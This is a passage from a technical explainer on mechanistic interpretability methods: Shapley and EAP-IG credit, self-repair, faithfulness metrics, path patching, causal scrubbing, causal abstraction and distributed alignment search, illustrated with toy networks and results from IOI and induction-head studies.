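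With enough steps, EAP-IG would give each head half the credit in both cases, because it averages the slope as x rises from 0 to 2. The slope of min(x, 1) is 1 over the first half of that range and 0 over the second, while the slope of max(x − 1, 0) is 0 and then 1, so both average 1/2. EAP-IG therefore detects the OR heads that EAP misses, but like the Shapley value, it does not distinguish OR from AND.

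Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million subsets, so a researcher would have to estimate the values by sampling random orders in which to remove the heads. Pairwise interaction terms require less computation, since 26 heads form only 325 pairs, but they can miss interactions among larger groups. If any one of three components is enough to perform a task, removing one or two of them from the intact model does no damage, so every pairwise interaction measured this way is 0.

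### Credit for a component shared by two tasks

In the earlier toy network, task 1 needs a, b and s, and task 2 needs c, d and s. If removing any one of a task's three components makes the task fail completely, each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3 on that task. So s scores 1/3 on both tasks, while a and b score 1/3 on task 1 and 0 on task 2.

The sum of a component's two scores depends on how the researcher measures each task, so a total twice as large as a's doesn't show that s is twice as important. Suppose task 1 uses a logit difference of 3 and task 2 uses an accuracy of 0.6. Then s gets a score of 1 on the first and 0.2 on the second, and 83% of its credit seems to come from task 1 only because of the units. Scores can also cancel. A component that adds 0.5 to one task and takes 0.5 from another gets a total of 0, the same as a component that does nothing.

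Adding a component's scores across tasks is meaningful only if the scores share a scale and the weight of each task is stated. If both scales run from 0 to 1, and task 1 has weight w and task 2 has weight 1 − w, the total is w/3 for a, (1 − w)/3 for c, and 1/3 for s. The weights could reflect how often each task occurs in use, or how much harm a failure would cause. The network doesn't determine them, and the total doesn't show which tasks s contributes to, so the separate scores are still needed.

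Backup components make credit harder to divide. Suppose the network also has a component t that feeds only d and can replace s there. Removing s still destroys task 1 but no longer affects task 2. Someone relying on a removal test would conclude that s is specific to task 1, although s performs the same function in both tasks when the network is intact. The Shapley value of s on task 2 falls from 1/3 to 1/12, while the values of c and d each rise to 5/12. A component's score can therefore change with what other components can do, even if its own behaviour stays the same.

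### Self-repair after ablation

Trained language models contain replacements of this kind, a phenomenon researchers call self-repair. The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example. McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on another prompt, and measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

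Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which lower the score of the leading answer in the intact model, also lowered it less when an attention layer had stopped promoting it. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The effect was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

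An ablation score combines self-repair and erasure, which are different responses. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output y = x + f, where x normally equals u. In self-repair, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is missing, so y is always u. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, in the first because f is a backup for x, and in the second because f was already cancelling x. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks erasing less rather than attention layers taking over.

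Researchers had earlier suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, teaches models to have backups. The Chinchilla model self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that have replacements, but they did not test this.

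Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define

self-repair = change in the right answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For some tokens, the logit rose after the ablation. A researcher therefore can't correct ablation scores by assuming that self-repair hides a fixed share of every effect, such as 70%.

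Some of this repair happens without any component taking over. Layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S before the model calculates its output. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new scale S′ is also smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head with no later components to respond to it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

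Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets 38% of the lost direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that layer normalisation accounts for a substantial part of self-repair, possibly 30%. Layer normalisation also makes every component interact slightly with every other component that writes to the same stream.

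McGrath and colleagues ask whether credit should go to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the components that compensate after its removal. The function v alone can't answer this question. If A normally produces the answer and B acts only when A is missing, v(A) = v(B) = 1, and the Shapley value assigns half the credit to each. But on an ordinary prompt A alone produces the answer, which only the direct effects show. Direct effects are therefore better for explaining how the model produced a particular answer, though ablation is better for predicting what would happen if someone removed A.

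### Finding the gates in a trained model

Researchers can also use the two directions of testing to look for AND and OR relations in real circuits. In *noising*, they corrupt edges in a clean run, and in *denoising*, they restore edges in a corrupted run. Chen, Yang and colleagues extract one circuit in each direction and compare them. They label an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive if both do.

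They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. For additive edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The AND edges into a component mostly came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head needed both a duplicate token head and a previous token head. The OR edges mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers add their contributions to the final output.

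Searching in both directions also found more complete circuits. Removing them damaged the task more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP cannot detect OR edges. Repeated searches also produced somewhat more similar circuits. For IOI circuits with 5,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two searches differed fell by 127 with ACDC and by about 510 with Edge Pruning, a method that learns a switch for each edge. Missing OR edges may therefore explain some of the variation between searches that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports.

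Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour no better than circuits found by noising alone. The number of edges of each kind depends heavily on the search method. ACDC finds nearly equal numbers of each kind, while EAP and Edge Pruning find far fewer OR edges. The labels also depend on circuit size. If the noising circuit is larger, some additive edges will appear only there and be labelled AND.

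Mixed relations are a more basic problem. Suppose a behaviour needs C together with either A or B. Corrupting A in the clean run has no effect because B is intact, and restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because C is still corrupted. Testing single edges in both directions therefore gives A a score of 0, although its Shapley value is 1/6. Chen and colleagues' analysis avoids this case by assuming that each gate leads directly to the output, which is rarely true in a deep network.

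Li and Subramani calculated the relevance coefficients on the corrupted prompt, while EAP-IG averages over points between the clean and corrupted prompts. This difference in the direction of testing may also contribute to the disagreement they found between EAP-IG and relevance patching.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

All of these calculations assume that v(S) has a definite value, but it depends on what replaces the missing components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much this matters for faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit retains when everything outside it is ablated. They started from the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, and varied three choices:

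- whether to ablate whole heads or only the edges outside the circuit
- whether to substitute an average or the activation from one other prompt
- whether to ablate a head everywhere or only at the positions in the sentence where the circuit doesn't use it

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating heads, and ablating every position gave lower scores than respecting the circuit's positions. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific edges and positions, had a median well above 100%. At that score, the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must be missing something that normally restrains the preference.

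A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after calculating the percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5/2.5 = 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%)/2 = 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI data, along with large differences between individual prompts. A circuit can look faithful on average because logit differences that are too large on some prompts offset those that are too small on others.

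They also examined a small transformer, compiled from a known program, that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in it carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit if ablation sets its activation to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if ablation substitutes the activation from another prompt, which changes nothing. Three search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In IOI, zero ablation tests whether the circuit also determines that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation leaves that information in place.

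Other measurements are less sensitive to the replacement values. When Li and Subramani used averages instead of zeros, the accuracy lost after removing component circuits correlated at 0.97 with the original results. They measured the damage from removing a circuit, while Miller and colleagues measured how well a circuit works with the rest of the model ablated. The second test disturbs far more of the model, which may be why the replacement values matter more there.

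### Subtracting the general-purpose parts

A simple way to isolate what is special to a task is to subtract what the model uses for everything. The researcher scores each weight on the task and on general text, takes the highest-scoring weights from each list, and keeps those that appear only in the task's list:

task-specific set = top weights for the task − top weights for general text

The same procedure works for components or edges. In the toy network, subtracting task 2's circuit from task 1's leaves {a, b}. This difference is useful for disabling task 1, because removing a and b does so and leaves task 2 intact. But it explains task 1 poorly, because a and b can't perform the task without s. If the shared part performs most of the computation, the difference may contain almost nothing of interest.

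Li and Subramani's component circuits are the closest available test of whether a set difference, which leaves the components exclusive to one task, is informative. It would be for addition, the only task whose exclusive components are important. For Boolean Logic, IOI and CopyColors, removing the exclusive components had little more effect than removing a random set of similar components. Li and Subramani suggest that these components are either noise from the attribution method or relevant parts that can't support the task on their own. Backups are another possible explanation, since a component that only one task uses will still seem unimportant if something else can replace it.

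The cutoffs also cause errors, because a weight that ranks just inside the general list is dropped from the task's set however important it is for the task, even though a weight ranked just outside the list stays. Subtracting the general score from the task score avoids this sharp boundary, but the researcher must then put the two scores on a common scale, as when adding credit across tasks.

Subtracting edges preserves more of the circuit. Task 1 uses the edge from s to b and task 2 uses the edge from s to d, so the subtraction keeps the edge through which s contributes to task 1. But both tasks also use the edge from the input to s, so the subtraction removes it. In the remaining circuit, s is still connected to b but no longer receives the input.

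## Unrolling a network into a tree of paths

In the toy network, subtracting one task's edges from the other's cut s off from its input. Describing the circuits as sets of whole paths avoids this problem. Task 1 uses the path from the input through s and b, and task 2 uses the path from the input through s and d. Although both tasks use s, they share no complete path, so a researcher can assign each path to exactly one task.

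A path tree shows this description as a diagram, with a separate copy of s for each task. Researchers use these trees to test claims about what a component does for one consumer but not another. The trees are easy to misread because the real network has only one s.

### One copy for each consumer

The Treeify procedure of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues finds a node with several consumers, copies it along with everything upstream of it, and gives each consumer its own copy. It repeats this until no node has more than one consumer. The order of copying does not affect the result.

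Their example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream. If A is the stream after the first layer, then

A(x) = f₀(x) + x

G(x) = f₁(A(x)) + A(x)

A has two consumers, f₁ and the final sum, so Treeify copies A together with f₀ and x. Within each copy of A, the input feeds both f₀ and the sum, so Treeify copies the input again. The result has four copies of the input:

G_T(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

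Each copy belongs to one path. The path from x₃ goes through f₀ and then f₁, the path from x₂ goes through f₁ only, the path from x₁ goes through f₀ only, and the path from x₀ goes straight to the output. When all four copies hold the same value, G_T equals G. The layer f₀ appears twice in the formula, once for each consumer of A.

Suppose a researcher suspects that f₁ does not use what f₀ writes, perhaps because f₁ is an attention layer that reads from a different subspace. To test this, the researcher sets x₃ to a counterfactual input and leaves the other three copies at the original, or reference, input. If the suspicion is right, the output should not change. The table shows the result for f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0.

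| Intervention | x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 12 |
| Change only the path through f₀ and f₁ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 4 |
| Change only the path through f₀ | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Change f₀ for both consumers | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 |

Changing x₃ alone lowers the output by 8, so the suspicion is wrong in this network. Ordinary patching of f₀ lowers the output by 10 but doesn't show that 8 of the 10 come through f₁.

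Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for chosen connections in the IOI circuit, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any set of paths. In their version, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. The copies of the input at the start of those paths get the reference input, and all the other copies get one shared counterfactual input.

### Refining an explanation of induction heads

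Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard explanation of induction heads in a model with two attention layers (0 and 1), eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head helps the model predict "athan". According to the explanation, a previous token head in layer 0 records at "athan" that the preceding token was "N". An induction head in layer 1 then matches the current "N" (the query) with that record (the key), attends to "athan" and copies it (the value).

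They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts and recorded its loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the actual next token. When every path through the model's two induction heads started from a counterfactual input, the loss changed by an average of 0.702 per token. This change defines the zero point of their scale:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss under the hypothesis / 0.702)

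A hypothesis scores 100% if the patched model has the same loss as the original on every token.

In the initial hypothesis, an induction head's query and value came directly from the tokens, and its key came only through the previous token head. Tested separately, the claims about the query, key and value explained 49%, 53% and 64% of the effect. Together they explained only 28.2%, which leaves an average change in loss of about 0.50. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in three steps.

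| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | | 28.2% |
| Positional | All three inputs may pass through any head in layer 0 that reads from the expected position | 48.6% |
| Long | The query and key may each draw on three tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | One induction head's key may also draw on the token at its own position | 73.5% |

The first step helped mainly with the value and the query, whose separate scores rose to 86.2% and 72.6%. Some layer 0 heads attend to their own position, so they write a transformed version of a token alongside the original. The induction heads seem to have learned to read both versions. The second step reflects layer 0 heads that attend to several recent tokens, which lets the model match patterns longer than a single word.

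They found the third step by looking for tokens on which the patched model did worse. These included "Bat" and "Newport" in texts where the same tokens had appeared before. They concluded that head 5 in layer 1 also performs a cruder operation they call parroting, which promotes tokens that tend to recur, whatever comes before them. This head therefore takes part in two computations, which the test could separate because parroting needs an additional path into the head's key.

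The rise from 28.2% to 73.5% should be interpreted with some caution, because each step allowed more paths and a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. A high score also doesn't show that a hypothesis is complete. Suppose five identical components vote and the majority decides the output. A hypothesis that includes any three of them would get a perfect score, even though it leaves out the other two.

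Whether a path matters also depends on the counterfactual input. In another experiment, GPT-2 Small usually continued prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number. Adding noise to the number in one head's input lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, and doing the same for a second head alone lowered it to 83.9%. Substituting a different number left the probability at 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model recognise that the token is a number, which would mean they matter for producing some number but not for choosing which one.

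### Causal scrubbing

A list of important paths doesn't specify what information the paths carry. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a more general test that includes this information. The researcher draws a simple graph of the algorithm that the network supposedly uses and says which component corresponds to each step.

In one example, the input is three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D outputs whether either check succeeded. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass A's check, so if the hypothesis is right, A's output on (8, 0, 4) can replace its output on (5, 6, 7) without affecting the behaviour. The third number and a further component, C, should not matter, so their values can come from any input.

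The algorithm makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows, working backwards from the output. For each step that is important under the hypothesis, it draws a new input on which that step has the same value as before, then does the same for the steps that feed into that one. If a component has several inputs that are unimportant under the hypothesis, they all come from one randomly chosen run. The algorithm follows one path at a time without building the whole tree, so two components that read from the same earlier component can receive its output on different inputs.

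Redwood Research applied the test to a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. One hypothesis specified what three heads contribute to the answer and what information two of them use, and it recovered 88% of the model's performance. A second hypothesis also specified what information the third head uses, and it recovered 72%. The test of this second hypothesis combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run, 42 of them feeding one head.

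In the same test, the simplest explanation of induction heads recovered 35% of performance on text where induction is likely to help, and a refined version recovered 86%. These figures are not directly comparable with the path patching results, because the text and the zero point of the scale differ, but in both cases the simple explanation left out most of the behaviour.

The percentages are hard to interpret. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the post, later admitted in comments on it to no longer knowing whether scores such as 20% and 50% meant that an explanation was mostly wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. Shlegeris also wrote that the post's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon such work within months. Others have had more success using the test on small models. One researcher found that an existing explanation of how a toy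 network does modular arithmetic held up well.

### Splitting a polysemantic unit

Causal scrubbing lets researchers rewrite the network before they test it, as long as the rewritten version gives the same output on every input. For example, they can copy a shared node, or split a polysemantic unit into parts that each have a single meaning, plus an error term.

Suppose a neuron outputs (cx₁ + dx₂)², where x₁ and x₂ are unrelated features. Expanding the square gives

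c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂

The first two terms each depend on one feature, and the third is interference between them. The hypothesis explains the first two and treats the third as noise, so the test replaces the third with its value on a random input. If the interference is noise to the rest of the network, the average loss should stay about the same, although the errors will fall on different examples. If a later component corrects for the interference, the replacement will break that correction and the loss will rise.

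In a large network, this approach means copying a group of neurons once for each feature they help compute. The developers of causal scrubbing concede that the explanation will generally be as large as the model would be if every unit had only one meaning, and they see no way around this. The rewrite also doesn't discover the features, so someone has to propose them before the test can check them.

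### States that the network cannot reach

In the two-layer example, if x₃ is set to 0 and the other copies to 1, f₁ receives 0 from f₀ while the final sum receives 2. The real f₀ has a single output, so it cannot send them different values.

The disagreement between copies matters most when the network relies on the copies being equal. Suppose the layer f₀ has learned to erase x, so that f₀(x) = −x and the network's output, x + f₀(x), is always 0. If the copy of x that goes straight to the output is 5 and the copy that feeds f₀ is 3, the tree outputs 2, which the network never produces.

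With longer paths, the tree can also combine more inputs than ordinary patching can. Consider a graph in which A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D. It has three paths from A to D: A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D. A researcher who patches components with activations from ordinary runs can make D depend on at most two inputs:

- If both B and C come from other runs, D depends on those two inputs, and the original input no longer has any effect.
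- If only B comes from another run, C combines the new B with the original A. D again depends on two inputs.

In the tree, D reads one copy of B, while C reads a second copy of B and its own copy of A. The three copies can be computed from three different inputs, all of which affect D.

This limit applies only to activations from unmodified runs. A researcher could patch B in one run, record the resulting mixed value of C, and insert it into another run where B comes from a third input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the inserted value comes from a run that already contained an intervention. Two steps of patching can therefore put the real network into the three-input state, although no single input would.

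### Shared errors become independent

A component's consumers also share its errors. Suppose a component outputs t + e, where t is the correct value and e is an error with mean 0 and variance σ². Two consumers pass this output on to the final answer with weights a and b. The variance of the error in the answer is

(a + b)²σ² in the real network

(a² + b²)σ² in a tree whose copies have independent errors

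The two variances differ by 2abσ². If the answer is an average, with a = b = 1/2, the real variance is σ² and the tree's is σ²/2, so the tree appears more accurate than the network. If the answer is a difference, with a = 1 and b = −1, the error cancels in the real network but has a variance of 2σ² in the tree.

Redwood Research acknowledges the first of these problems. Sampling correlated terms independently can reduce the variance of their sum, which may make a hypothesis look better than it is. Splitting the interference from a polysemantic neuron into two terms and sampling each separately would have the same effect.

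Path patching limits the problem by using one counterfactual input for all the paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of three components that compute the same function f, followed by one that averages their outputs. If all three components receive the same counterfactual input, the average is f of that input, which is a normal value, but if they receive different inputs, the average is a mixture that the later layers may never have received before.

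Reuse also works for erasure, where x and f₀(x) always cancel. Giving both paths the same new input leaves the output at 0, so the test correctly treats the pair as unimportant. But under a hypothesis where only one of the paths is important, the two still get different inputs and no longer cancel.

### How fast the tree grows

Each residual block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can now go either through the block or around it. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and Treeify needs one copy of the input for each. GPT-2 Small has 24 residual blocks if each attention layer and each MLP block counts as one, which gives

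2²⁴ = 16,777,216 paths

The first attention layer appears in the tree 8,388,608 times, and the last MLP block appears once. The number of paths grows much faster if each head is a separate node, because each attention layer then multiplies it by 13, for the 12 heads and the route around them. Each MLP block still multiplies it by 2. Twelve layers give 26¹², or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ paths, even without counting token positions separately.

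Path patching can avoid most of this work. With only two inputs, many copies of a component compute the same value, so the software can calculate it once and reuse it. If only the path from x through A to f₁ matters in the two-layer example, the test computes

f₁(f₀(x_c) + x_r) + f₀(x_c) + x_c

where x_r is the reference input and x_c is the counterfactual input. The value f₀(x_c) appears twice but needs only one calculation.

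Causal scrubbing can reuse less computation because it keeps drawing new inputs. In the worst case, its running time grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. This is less severe than exponential growth with the size of the model, since a hypothesis can combine many components into one node, but detailed hypotheses are still slow to test.

The number of paths is also a poor guide to how complicated a behaviour is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that a small set of fairly short paths often contributes most of the effect in a residual network. Counting copies would make early components look more important just because more routes lead from them to the output. Any measure of credit has to either add up the effects of a component's copies or, like the edge scores discussed earlier, keep the original component and score its connections.

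### Causal abstraction leaves the graph uncopied

Geiger and colleagues describe another way to compare a network with a proposed algorithm, treating both as causal models. A researcher changes a component in the network, makes the corresponding change in the algorithm, and checks whether the two give the same output. The change is usually activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests where the outputs match.

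Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that component h stores the sum of the first two. The base input is 1 + 2 + 3, and another input is 4 + 5 + 6. If a researcher copies h from the second run into the first, the hypothesis predicts an output of (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. An actual output of 12 supports the hypothesis.

Causal scrubbing would test the same hypothesis with a different replacement for h, taken from a run whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as 3 + 0 + 8. If the hypothesis is right, the output should remain 6. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose inputs and never intervenes on the algorithm itself. The test shows whether the network treats two runs as equivalent, but not whether changing the stored sum changes the answer in the way the algorithm predicts.

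An interchange intervention on h treats it as one component by giving all of its consumers the same new value. The framework can still represent claims about a single consumer, because Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that change the input one component receives from another. It can also treat a direction spread across many neurons as one variable, which is the basis of distributed alignment search. Researchers can therefore separate the uses of a shared component without copying the graph.

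Each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Under the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters, causal scrubbing permits no replacements, so the hypothesis passes automatically. Causal abstraction can reject it, because the proposed algorithm also has to predict the output after each intervention. But tests on the uncopied graph may miss a failure that occurs only when two consumers receive values from different runs. These tests also need much less computation, since each one takes time proportional to the size of the graph, although the number of possible interventions is exponential.

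### A stricter test or a more precise hypothesis

One view is that copying makes causal scrubbing stricter than tests on the original graph, because the tree allows more combinations of inputs and so gives a hypothesis more chances to fail. Another view is that copying mainly makes hypotheses more expressive. Without copying, a researcher who believes that a head in layer 0 matters only to one head in layer 5 has to call the layer 0 head either important or unimportant for the whole network.

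Each view is right about a different use of the tree. If a path patching hypothesis treats every path through a component the same way, the result is the same as patching the component in the original graph. The tree then only adds the option of treating the paths differently, without making the test stricter. Causal scrubbing can draw a new input for each important copy, which tests combinations that ordinary patching would not produce. This test is stricter, but failing it is weaker evidence against a hypothesis if the combination could never occur in the network.

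The choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For the IOI circuit, a researcher might claim that the S-inhibition heads matter only because they affect where the name movers attend. This is a claim about paths, so the researcher can express it exactly with a tree but not with a list of components. Copying components in the tree does no harm as long as nobody treats the copies as separate parts of the network.

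Other questions depend on a shared component having only one copy. Suppose a model predicts the readings of several sensors in a room, and all its predictions rely on one internal estimate of whether an object is still there. A researcher could try to find that estimate by looking for a component that affects every prediction. In the tree, each prediction has its own copy of the estimate, so the researcher can't find it this way.

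The same applies to changing a model. The two copies of s in the toy network's path tree share one set of weights, so editing or training one copy also changes the other. If θ stands for the weights of s, and θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights of its two copies, the gradient of the loss L is

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂θ₁ + ∂L/∂θ₂

An update that improves s for task 1 can therefore damage it for task 2, or the two gradients can cancel and leave s unchanged. To predict either result from the tree, a researcher has to record which nodes are copies of the same component, which restores the sharing that the tree removed.

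## Splitting activations into features and subspaces

A path tree copies a shared component without changing what the component carries. Another approach keeps the graph as it is and splits the component's activations into parts, so that one part can belong to task 1 and another to task 2.

Many neurons are polysemantic, and one variable may be spread over several neurons, so researchers look for other directions in the activation space. Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for the directions that carry the variables of an algorithm the network might use. Sparse autoencoders are trained on the activations alone to find a set of directions, with only a few active on any input.

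### Two variables in two neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a tiny network that checks whether two statements, p and q, are both true. Each variable is 1 for true and 0 for false, and the network has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive, which happens only when p and q are both 1. Both neurons carry both variables, so neither neuron belongs to p or q alone. But the two values are just the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating it back gives two new axes:

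y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = p

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = q

An interchange intervention can test whether an axis carries p by copying the value on that axis from one run (the source) into another (the base). Suppose p is 0 and q is 1 in the base, and both are 1 in the source. If the axis carries p, the intervention should make the answer "true".

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
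| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the neuron h₁ fails because it moves only part of p, along with part of q. This failure would be easy to miss because swapping h₁ gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, or 94%. A network that always output "false" would score 75%.

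### Learning the rotation

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher proposes an algorithm, assigns a number of rotated dimensions to each of its variables, and leaves the remaining dimensions for everything else. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
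2. Copy the dimensions assigned to one variable from the source vector into the base vector.
3. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same change to its variable, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

The network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure as activation patching in a transformed basis. In the original version, the researcher must find the right number of dimensions by trial and error. A later version, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns this number with a mask over the rotated dimensions.

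Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and classifies whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The proposed algorithm computes the two equalities separately, then compares them. With 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated dimensions for each equality, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% in the first layer. The best alignment found by searching over groups of neurons scored 60%, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. A researcher who considered only sets of neurons would have concluded that the network doesn't compute the two equalities.

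The subspace that DAS found for the first equality could not be split to recover the identity of the first object. The attempt scored about 51%, which is roughly chance, so the network seems to store whether the objects match rather than their identities.

The result was different for BERT, a language model from Google, on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In layer 9, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal", again with 100% accuracy. But this subspace divided almost perfectly into two smaller ones that each represented a single word. A subspace that passes the test for one variable may therefore still contain smaller parts that should be treated separately.

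A successful split also leaves one kind of sharing in place, because separating p from q doesn't separate the consumers of p.

### How flexible the map may be

A perfect interchange intervention accuracy is weaker evidence the more freely the researcher may transform the activations before swapping them.

Unlike a rotation, a more flexible map can bend straight lines. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that every output remains reachable. A sufficiently flexible map can then recognise each input from its activations and send each swapped combination to a state that produces the required answer. Because such a map works like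 a lookup table, its success gives almost no information about the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models against an IOI algorithm whose one variable records the order of the names. A flexible map reached nearly perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the network for comparing equalities, rotations worked well in the first layer and poorly in the last, while flexible maps worked almost perfectly in every layer. A claim about where a network stores a variable can therefore depend on the choice of map.

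One reply is to allow only linear maps. The same experiments give this some support, because linear maps came close to perfect accuracy on the largest Pythia model only after it was fully trained. But the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that they sometimes don't.

Another reply is that a good alignment should also predict what happens on new inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that the choice of which maps to allow should be tied to generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues accept that their proof describes an extreme form of overfitting and guarantees nothing about unseen inputs. But they measured accuracy on held-out examples with the same structure as the training examples, so an ordinary test set is not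 enough to rule out a vacuous map. A stricter test would change that structure.

### Spurious directions under linear maps

Linear maps can also be misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an alignment joins two directions that are unrelated in the network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

Their thought experiment takes a model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are" and adds a neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject. No later component reads this neuron. Suppose its value g is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and another direction, which determines the verb, has a value n of −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Then (g, n) is (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter".

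A 45-degree rotation gives an axis that combines g and n equally. Moving the value on this axis from the second sentence into the first adds 2 to both coordinates, so the result is (0, 1) and the model outputs "are". This makes gender appear to control the verb, although both subjects are singular and the model never uses g. In this example, swapping g or n alone reveals the error because the verb doesn't change. In a real model, the researcher doesn't know in advance which directions a learned axis combines.

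Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in pretrained models on syntactic agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Makelov and colleagues had earlier described similar illusions that rely on normally inactive directions, and Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions is not inherently a problem. The new examples are harder to dismiss this way because the model normally uses the direction that changes the output. High accuracy under swapping is therefore necessary but not sufficient for assigning a subspace to a variable.

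### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

A rotation of a 768-dimensional space has only 768 axes, so it can't give each of a thousand features an axis of its own. If a model stores features in superposition, some of them would have to share. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by learning a larger set of directions, called a dictionary, which need not be perpendicular. It converts an activation vector x into feature activations f and then tries to rebuild x from them:

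f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

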